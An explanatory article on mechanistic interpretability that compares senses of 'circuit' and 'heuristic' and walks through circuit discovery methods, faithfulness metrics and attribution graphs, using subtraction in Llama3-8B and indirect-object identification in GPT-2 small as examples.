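# Decomposing language-model behaviour into heuristics and circuits

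## What "circuit" and "heuristic" mean

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell just by reading these weights how the network gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability is the field that studies how it does so. Much of the field uses decomposition, in which researchers split the network's computation into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the parts together account for the behaviour.

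Very roughly, a *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out a task, and a *heuristic* is a simple rule whose effect adds to the effects of many other rules. But researchers use each word in at least five senses. Someone who hears that a model "does arithmetic with heuristics" may or may not conclude that it will fail on unfamiliar sums, depending on what they think a heuristic is.

### One subtraction inside a transformer

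Almost every large language model is a transformer, an architecture that passes text through a stack of layers. The short prompt "226 - 68 =", which the model Llama3-8B should complete with 158, is enough to introduce a transformer's parts. This prompt is the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how four such models do arithmetic.

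A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, the units of the model's vocabulary. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt comes out as four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer is a single token too. This is easy to overlook and matters a good deal. Children learn to subtract digit by digit, with borrowing, and here the model gets no digits. (Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model which splits numbers into single digits might turn out to work differently.)

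The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each position in the prompt now has its own running vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes a result y from the stream x and adds it back, so the next layer receives x + y.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. *Attention heads* carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, and these weights are called its attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream a transformed copy of the vectors at the positions with high weight. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a token, they mean only that this weight is high. In the subtraction example, a few heads copy information about the operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

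*MLP layers* (short for multi-layer perceptron) work within one position. Each consists of thousands of *neurons*, and its output, leaving out constant terms, is

$$\mathbf{h}_{out} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a number that depends on the input, and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is a vector that is fixed after training. A neuron can therefore affect later parts of the model only by adding more or less of its own vector.

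After the last layer the model normalises the stream at the equals sign and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*. A standard formula turns the logits $\ell_t$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

If all goes well, 158 has the highest logit. Because the final stream is a sum, one can work out each neuron's direct share in that logit. Apart from the normalisation, it is $a_n (\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{u}_{158})$, where $\mathbf{u}_{158}$ is the matrix's vector for the token 158. Bookkeeping of this kind makes it tempting to treat the whole computation as a pile of separable contributions. (It is less innocent than it looks, since a neuron also changes what later layers receive.)

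### Why anyone splits the computation

An observer can infer little from the answer 158 alone about how the model produced it. There are 501,501 subtractions with whole-number operands from 0 to 1,000 whose result is not negative. A model might store many of the answers individually, follow a procedure that works for every subtraction, or combine rules that each cover some of them. Output tests can't distinguish these methods on prompts where they give the same answer, and the prompts where they differ may be untested.

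In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They compare gaining this understanding to reverse engineering an engine or software. The engineer breaks the object into parts, forms hypotheses about what the parts do, and tests the hypotheses. If a test fails, the engineer may have described a part incorrectly or divided the object in the wrong way.

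Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also argue for studying small parts of a network. Claims about a whole network are rarely both interesting and robustly true. A claim about a handful of connected neurons can be clearly tested by editing the weights and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted, but it covers much less of the network. Olah and colleagues think researchers could, with enough effort, break statements about a whole model down into statements about its circuits, but they offer this as a hope.

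The value of a decomposition depends largely on what it predicts about new inputs, and discussing those predictions requires three terms. The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, including how often it supplies each one. If an experimenter trains a small network on random pairs of numbers below 100, the distribution is that sampling rule. For a language model it is an enormous mixture of text, and it is often unclear whether "226 - 68 = 158" occurred in it. A model has *memorised* an answer when it produces it through a stored link between that particular input and output. It *generalises* when it behaves correctly on inputs that were absent from training. "Generalises" is misleading unless the new inputs are specified. A three-digit subtraction that happened not to occur in the training text is new in a much weaker sense than a subtraction of nine-digit numbers,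 or one embedded in a story about apples.

The distinction between memorising and generalising is less clear when a model stores a rule, because one rule can cover many inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which make up roughly 26,000 of the half million subtractions. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic by algorithm or by memory and answered "neither". They place the mechanism somewhere in between, as a collection of memorised rules. An *algorithm* is a procedure with a short description that covers every input of a task, including sizes absent from the training data.

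This kind of research is usually called *mechanistic interpretability*, though people argue about that label too. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term. The strict use covers research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a network's internals. The other two are cultural, and refer either to the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety or to the whole of interpretability. The confusion comes from the term's history. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels an image classifier responds to. His line of work moved from images to language in 2021, but researchers in natural-language processing had been publishing on the internals of language models since about 2016 and had already been through many of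 the same debates. The strict use is the best one for judging evidence because it requires a causal claim. Under the looser uses, a paper can count as "mechanistic" even if it only reports which neurons are active when a model gets a sum right.

### Circuits

The term "circuit" entered interpretability through research on vision models. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They analysed it in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a layer's activations and often as a single neuron. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one car-detecting neuron responds to wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and windows in the upper part. The team also worked out from the weights how a family of neurons detects curves.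 They then set new weights by hand to implement the same method, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

The edges of such a circuit are the trained weights, so the circuit is the same for every image. Someone who understood every part could work out its response to any new image, but in practice nobody understands every part. Olah and colleagues report many smaller weights whose role they do not know, and some neurons respond to unrelated things (one responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs). If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them has to represent 25 pairs of meanings.

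Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use a coarser notion of a circuit and point out the difference. They explained how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. Their circuit is the part of the model's computational graph responsible for this behaviour. Its nodes are components of the model, in this case 26 whole attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others keep attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output.

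These heads count as a circuit if the model still does the task when the experimenter switches off the other heads by fixing their outputs at an average. Wang and colleagues also ask that a circuit include everything the model uses for the task and nothing irrelevant. People therefore often define a circuit as "the smallest set of components sufficient for a task", which is close to Nikankin and colleagues' definition for arithmetic.

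The 26 heads do not perform the task alone. The MLP layers kept running throughout, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them after the first, the model could no longer do it. The task is also defined by a particular set of prompts, here sentences from 15 templates, and a particular way of scoring them. Wang and colleagues mostly compare the two names, and GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task partly because the earlier work on its circuit allows comparison, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The gap presumably arises because there the right name has to be more probable than every other token, not only the other name. A circuit that explains the comparison of names need not explain the remaining failures.

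People easily conflate these two notions. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe circuits as groups of components that closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task, citing both the vision work and the GPT-2 work. This description fits the 26 heads well but the curve detectors badly, because nobody identified the curve circuit by a score on a task.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, return to features, on the ground that whole heads and MLP layers play many unrelated roles across different texts. They train a substitute for the MLP layers, built from features that are rarely active and easier to interpret, and use it to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, its tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later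 feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of $s$ on this prompt times a connection weight. If $s$ is inactive, the edge disappears. The connection weight itself also depends on the prompt's attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Another prompt therefore has another graph.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output. It shows little influence from "National", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word works mainly by changing where attention goes, which the graph leaves out. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as partially revealing the steps behind a particular output.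 The page for the resulting software, *circuit-tracer*, uses the phrase "circuit / attribution graph", as if the two terms were interchangeable. Ameisen and colleagues can also examine weights that hold across prompts, which are closer to what "circuit" means in work on vision models, but they often find these harder to interpret because the weights interfere with one another.

Some theoretical discussions use "circuit" for a piece of the computation described by how complex it is and how much of the model's error it removes, regardless of where it sits in the network. *Subprocess* is a less confusing name for such a piece. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units, because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations may extend over several layers. If they are right, an interesting part of the computation could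 be made up of small parts of many components.

Computer scientists used the word "circuit" long before interpretability researchers did. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) with a fixed number of input bits. For example, an adder for two 8-bit numbers can be correct on all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but it has no input for a ninth bit, so longer numbers require a bigger circuit. An algorithm adds a short recipe for building the circuit of every size. For addition, the recipe is to repeat the same one-digit unit for each digit and pass the carry to the next unit. The interpretability senses of "circuit" are different but easy to confuse with this one, because Olah and colleagues found places where InceptionV1 combines features by something like AND, OR and XOR.

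Below, "circuit" without a qualifier means, as in the GPT-2 work, a subset of a model's components claimed to perform a specified task on a specified set of prompts.

### Heuristics

In ordinary use, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that people adopt because it takes little effort and is often right, though sometimes wrong. Olah and colleagues use the word in roughly this way for some neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and they call these neurons one of several heuristics for finding boundaries. A change of texture within a single object would presumably activate them too.

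Nikankin and colleagues use "heuristic" to mean an identifiable pattern in the input that activates a neuron, together with the tokens whose logits that neuron raises. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 activates on results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 - 68, this rule is correct but incomplete, rather than approximate like a rule of thumb, because the answer does lie in that range but so do 30 other whole numbers. Many such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they form what the paper calls a *bag of heuristics*. The phrase implies that the behaviour comes from many rules acting largely independently, with no single procedure organising them. Below, "heuristic" on its own means roughly this type of rule, a simple one inside the network that responds to a pattern in the input by raising or lowering certain outputs.

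*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 LessWrong post, uses "heuristic" much more broadly, for any local, interpretable and simple function that the network has learned from the training data. Examples include Boolean and arithmetic operations, looking up a fact, adding to a "dog" direction when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both active, and even the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The post acknowledges that its definition isn't settled, and that almost anything decomposes into heuristics if enough of them are allowed. A single gate of a perfect adder is a heuristic in this sense, so the word no longer implies error.

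Other uses of "heuristic" emphasise the errors a shortcut can cause. Image models are more likely than people to recognise elephants by their hide instead of their shape, and to identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Sharkey and colleagues give both as examples of how humans and AI systems with similar competence may use different heuristics. Relying on fingers works as long as the fish in the photographs are being held, so a model that does this would probably have trouble with a fish in a river.

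"Heuristic" can also have a purely negative meaning, covering whatever is not search or an algorithm. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* includes a prediction along these lines, that the heuristics inside AI systems will grow more and more general but still not separate naturally into an objective, a world model and search. The post does not accept the opposition, however, and prefers to treat search and planning, where models do them, as made of heuristics. Claims that use the negative definition are also hard to support with evidence. Researchers can recover simple rules more easily than complicated structures (a point the post raises against the hypothesis), so failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence that there is none.

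"Heuristic" has a different meaning in *heuristic arguments*, which the Alignment Research Center studies. These arguments estimate a mathematical quantity without proving its value. For example, suppose we want the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, since the digits 0 to 9 average 4.5. The digit for 101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate to 90.5. The Center wants to estimate properties of neural networks this way, such as how often a model does something rare and harmful. The heuristic is then part of someone's reasoning about the network, and the network itself may contain no rules of thumb.

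| Sense | Unit it applies to | How one would test it | What it implies about new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: features joined by weights | Features and the trained weights between them | Edit or rebuild the weights and predict the change | The same weights apply to every input, so a complete description would give predictions everywhere |
| Circuit: subset of components | Heads, MLP layers or neurons | Switch off the rest and rerun the task | Nothing beyond the prompts and the score used, without further tests |
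| Circuit: graph for one prompt | Features active on that prompt and their effects on one another | Change a feature's activation and compare the result with the graph | Nothing directly, since another prompt has another graph |
| Circuit: subprocess | Any part of the computation, wherever it sits | Measure its complexity and the error it removes | Depends on whether it still removes error outside the data used for the measurement |
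| Circuit: Boolean | Logic gates with a fixed number of inputs | Check every input, or prove the result | A correct circuit is exact for its own input size and undefined for larger ones |
| Heuristic: rule of thumb | A rule or a whole procedure | Count how often it is right | Mostly right on familiar kinds of input, with some errors |
| Heuristic: neuron rule | One neuron | Compare its activations with the pattern, then remove it and measure the damage | It should activate wherever the pattern occurs; the final answer depends on the other neurons as well |
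| Heuristic: local simple function | A small step anywhere in the network | Check that the function reproduces what that step computes | Nothing by itself, since a step of an exact algorithm also qualifies |
| Heuristic: shortcut | A correlation that the model exploits | Find or make inputs that break the correlation | Failure where the correlation breaks |
| Heuristic: neither search nor algorithm | Usually the behaviour as a whole | Look for a general procedure inside the model | People often infer poor generalisation, though the definition does not entail it |
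| Heuristic argument | A mathematical quantity, such as a model's average error | Compare the estimate with the true value | An estimate that could be wrong |

### Part or whole

Some researchers use "heuristic" for a small part of a network, and others use it for a model's whole way of doing a task. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* uses it for parts, and says that a network generalises when it combines the heuristics it has learned in ways absent from the training data. Sharkey and colleagues use it for a whole way of recognising an elephant or a fish when they write that humans and image models may use different heuristics. So two people who agree on every fact about a model could still appear to disagree, with one saying that it copes with new inputs thanks to its heuristics and the other that it will fail on them because it relies on a heuristic.

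The dispute is also partly about substance, because a whole can be more or less reliable than its parts. Suppose three neurons responded to 226 - 68 with the rules "between 150 and 180", "ends in 8" and "leaves 2 when divided by 3". Each rule allows many numbers, but only 158 satisfies all three. Flawless parts can also form an unreliable whole. A chain of three flawless one-digit adders gives the wrong total for every pair of four-digit numbers, because it has no adder for the thousands digits.

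Llama3-8B gets some arithmetic prompts wrong, so its arithmetic as a whole is heuristic in the everyday sense, whatever its internal mechanism. The finding that single neurons in it respond to ranges of numbers is about the model's parts, and a model that never made a mistake could also have such neurons.

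## Finding a circuit and scoring it

Researchers looking for a circuit first choose a task, a set of prompts and the parts of the model to treat as units. Each of these choices partly determines the result. They then pair each prompt with a similar one that lacks the information needed for the answer, swap activations between the two, and keep the units where the swap changes the output. Finally, they ablate everything else and score what remains.

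The usual worked example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. GPT-2 small is very weak by current standards, but researchers have returned to this circuit repeatedly, so it illustrates well what the procedure produces and where it is fragile.

### Task, units and contrasting prompts

Wang and colleagues scored the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." by its *logit difference*, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average over 100,000 such sentences is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability is only 49%, so much of the probability goes to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those words, so the search would miss a component that helped the model produce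 a name at all by raising both names' logits equally.

The units were whole attention heads at particular token positions. If a head has two functions, a circuit built from these units has to include both. A finer option is to use *edges*, the connections from one component to a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change a head's contribution to the input of one later component without changing its contribution to the others. A circuit made of edges can therefore include head A's effect on head B and exclude A's other effects.

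Wang and colleagues made the contrasting prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Rachel gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. The comparison therefore can't detect anything a component does identically in both versions, such as signalling that a name comes next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the experimenter replaced one of the original names with a random one, the task would become preferring the right name to a random one, and the circuit for that could be different.

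### Patching backwards from the answer

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on the contrasting prompt and stores its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces one head's output with the stored value and lets the later layers compute from there. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head was carrying information that the answer depended on.

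An attention head can affect the answer directly or through other heads, and plain activation patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues therefore used *path patching*, which sends the replaced output only to chosen later components, without passing through any other attention head. This let them start at the logits and work backwards.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, directly raise the logit difference. On average they give "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the team passed names through the heads' weights and looked at which tokens scored highest. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, do the same with the sign reversed, so patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues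 speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The team then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends from a given position, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position has the larger effect, and the team used another round of patching to find the heads that supply it.

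| Head type | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", the word after the first "John" | First "John" | Records there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
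| Name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Varies from head to head | Takes over when the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Most types of head had several copies, so they knocked out all the name movers at once to look for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. An ablation can therefore make an important head look dispensable. The team added the eight backup heads with the largest direct effect to the circuit. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random, but they did not test this.

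### Three criteria

After identifying the heads, Wang and colleagues checked the circuit against three criteria. To test *faithfulness*, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the contrasting prompts, computed separately for each template to preserve the grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical routes in parallel and needs only one. A circuit containing just one route would be perfectly faithful but miss half of the mechanism. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. The experimenter removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, and the two should still match whichever set is removed. There are far too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole head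 types gave small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and nobody has a simple explanation for them.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter, even if only after the experimenter removes some of the others. Without that allowance, the criterion would exclude the backup heads. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

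The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence named "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This is better evidence of understanding than a high score on the original templates, because the team did not use these inputs to find the circuit. The evidence is still modest, though. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

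### What the score depends on

Most recent work measures faithfulness relative to a floor. If $m$ is the score on the task, $c$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the *empty circuit*, meaning the model with everything ablated, then

$$F(c) = \frac{m(c) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model scores 1.0 and a circuit scores 0.9. If the empty circuit scores 0.2, the faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. If the empty circuit scores 0.6, the faithfulness drops to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, because more of the same performance is possible without the circuit. On a two-choice task scored by accuracy, guessing alone scores about 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the empty circuit's score, so their method would give 0.9 here. For their task this presumably makes little difference, because a model with no information about the names should have a logit difference near zero.

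Both $m(c)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ depend on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including the unit, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. When they rescored the indirect-object circuit, ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specified positions, which they consider the best match for what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Using activations from individual contrasting prompts instead of averages as the replacement values lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position.

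The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. The percentages also vary widely between prompts. The middle half can span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits on those prompts, which puts the denominator close to zero. So the 87% describes the average prompt, and on many individual prompts the circuit and the model behave differently.

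Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is the correct one. Their example is a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a known program, so its algorithm is known. The program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero destroys the positions and breaks the program, which suggests the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, which suggests it doesn't. Whether it belongs depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. The same kind of choice arises with GPT-2, where Miller and colleagues recommend ablating to zero if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and ablating to an average if the production of a name is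 taken as given.

A bare percentage also leaves open how good a circuit ought to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The strict tests have three requirements:

- The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- After the removal of the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
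- Every edge should matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

Two circuits in Tracr models passed all of these tests, and the indirect-object circuit failed all of them. That failure is less serious than it sounds, because the first test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that kept 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail it. A pass on either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

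Comparisons with random circuits are more favourable to the indirect-object circuit, which is more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Yet Shi and colleagues could delete about a fifth of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head was necessary, because they tested heads, not edges, and allowed themselves to remove other heads first. Shi and colleagues tested each edge with the rest of the circuit in place, so an edge with a working backup counts as unnecessary.

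### Automated search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this with a program called ACDC, which works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and discarding those that hardly affect the result. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that people had already found, but it needs a separate run of the model for every edge.

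*Edge attribution patching* replaces all these runs with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the estimated effect of patching is

$$\Delta m \approx \left(\mathbf{a}_u^{\text{contrast}} - \mathbf{a}_u^{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{x}_v}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\mathbf{x}_v$ is the input of $v$. The bracket is the size of the swap, and the derivative gives the sensitivity of the score to a small change at $v$. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model. The program then sorts the edges and searches for the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target score.

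The estimate treats the model as linear between the two prompts, so it can be badly wrong. If a head's attention weight on some token is almost 1, a small change barely affects it and the derivative is near zero, even though the full swap might move the attention to a different token. EAP-IG, a variant that uses *integrated gradients*, averages the derivative at several points between the two runs, typically five.

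Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, were surprised to find that the rough estimate identified circuits better than ACDC did. Such tests often measure overlap with a circuit that people found earlier, which Miller and colleagues consider misleading if the earlier circuit was found with a different ablation. In their Tracr models, three automated methods seemed to make mistakes until the search and the reference circuit used the same ablation, and then all three were perfect. Automated methods also don't interpret the nodes they find, for example by labelling one a "name mover". *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this lack of interpretation their major downside.

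*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how four models handle the concept of animacy, is a fair example of current practice. It ranks edges with EAP-IG and keeps the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. To score a circuit, it starts from the contrasting prompt and patches in the circuit's edges from the original, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues did. Miller and colleagues point out that information from the original prompt can then leak through edges outside the circuit. The paper also computes a ratio for each pair of prompts and then averages the ratios, which gave higher figures for the indirect-object circuit than averaging first. Neither choice is a mistake, but together they mean that the paper's 85% doesn't measure the same thing as the 87% reported for the indirect-object circuit in 2022.

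### Benchmarks for circuit finders

With the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fixed the prompts, contrasts and scoring so that search methods could compete on equal terms. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. If $c_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(c_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(c_k)|\,dk$$

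The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises with a circuit's performance and has no upper limit, so a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may well outperform the full model and score higher as a result. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises a circuit equally for performing better or worse than the full model, so the best score is 0. CMD suits anyone who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

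EAP-IG did best on average. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder questions of a school science test in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.22. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse than expected because they ran this slow method on too few examples. A more fundamental reason they mention is that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

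A low CMD is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, because circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range that CMD integrates over. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% would still have a CMD of about 0.03.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports low faithfulness for small circuits. At 5% of the edges in GPT-2, a circuit that edge attribution found on sentences with the right name first ("When Mary and John...") had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those same sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names the other way round. A negative score means that the circuit did worse than an empty one. No circuit in this comparison scored above 0.42 on any variant, including those with passive sentences, filler text or a third person. Because these circuits do poorly even on the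 sentences they were found on, their low scores elsewhere don't show that circuits fail to transfer to new sentence forms. Miller and colleagues had already found that the hand-made circuit also scores better on the second word order.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective techniques in a shared task built on the benchmark were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) targets interactions between components with a method called JuntaLearner, and tests it on twelve combinations of model and task. A rival method, MAttr, does better on CPR, but mostly because its circuits outperform the full model. JuntaLearner does better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the twelve combinations, compared with 1.0 for MAttr.

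All of these rankings use faithfulness to tell good circuits from bad ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) checks this on tasks from InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain known circuits. It runs four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, 30 times per task and compares circuits of equal size from the same method. The worse of two such circuits sometimes has the higher faithfulness score, so choosing by score would discard the better one. How often this happens depends on the ablation.

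### Graphs built on a replacement model

Edge attribution gives one circuit for a whole set of prompts, whereas Ameisen and colleagues build a separate attribution graph for each prompt. They replace the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

When they ran an 18-layer model with this substitute in place of its MLP layers, it produced the original's most likely next token on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Because this gap is large, they add an error term at every layer and position for the prompt under study, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The resulting *local replacement model*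 matches the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this match is guaranteed by construction and holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain anything.

How much the graphs explain depends on how much of the influence comes from error terms. These terms are nodes with no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back past them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) clearly defines the two usual scores. The *completeness score* is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. (This is unrelated to completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense.) The *replacement score* is the fraction of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing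 through an error node. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, completeness is 0.80 but replacement is only 0.61, because small gaps at each step add up over a long path.

Graphs have to be even smaller to be readable, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, this lowers the completeness score from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that earlier circuits made of sparse features also scored low when they were small enough for researchers to interpret, with a faithfulness of 0.21, and that removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

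Newer transcoders do somewhat better. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a design that treats each layer separately. Scores from different models and prompts are not really comparable, and a high score is easy to get if the graph doesn't have to be readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows this by building graphs from the model's own neurons. When all the neurons are included, the replacement score is 1.0 because nothing is missing. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders beats the neurons and another does not.

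A graph with a high replacement score might still describe a different mechanism from the one in the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merges them into features in layer 1. This graph is much easier to follow, but it doesn't show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another along part of the chain. If they also do this in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents its mechanism.

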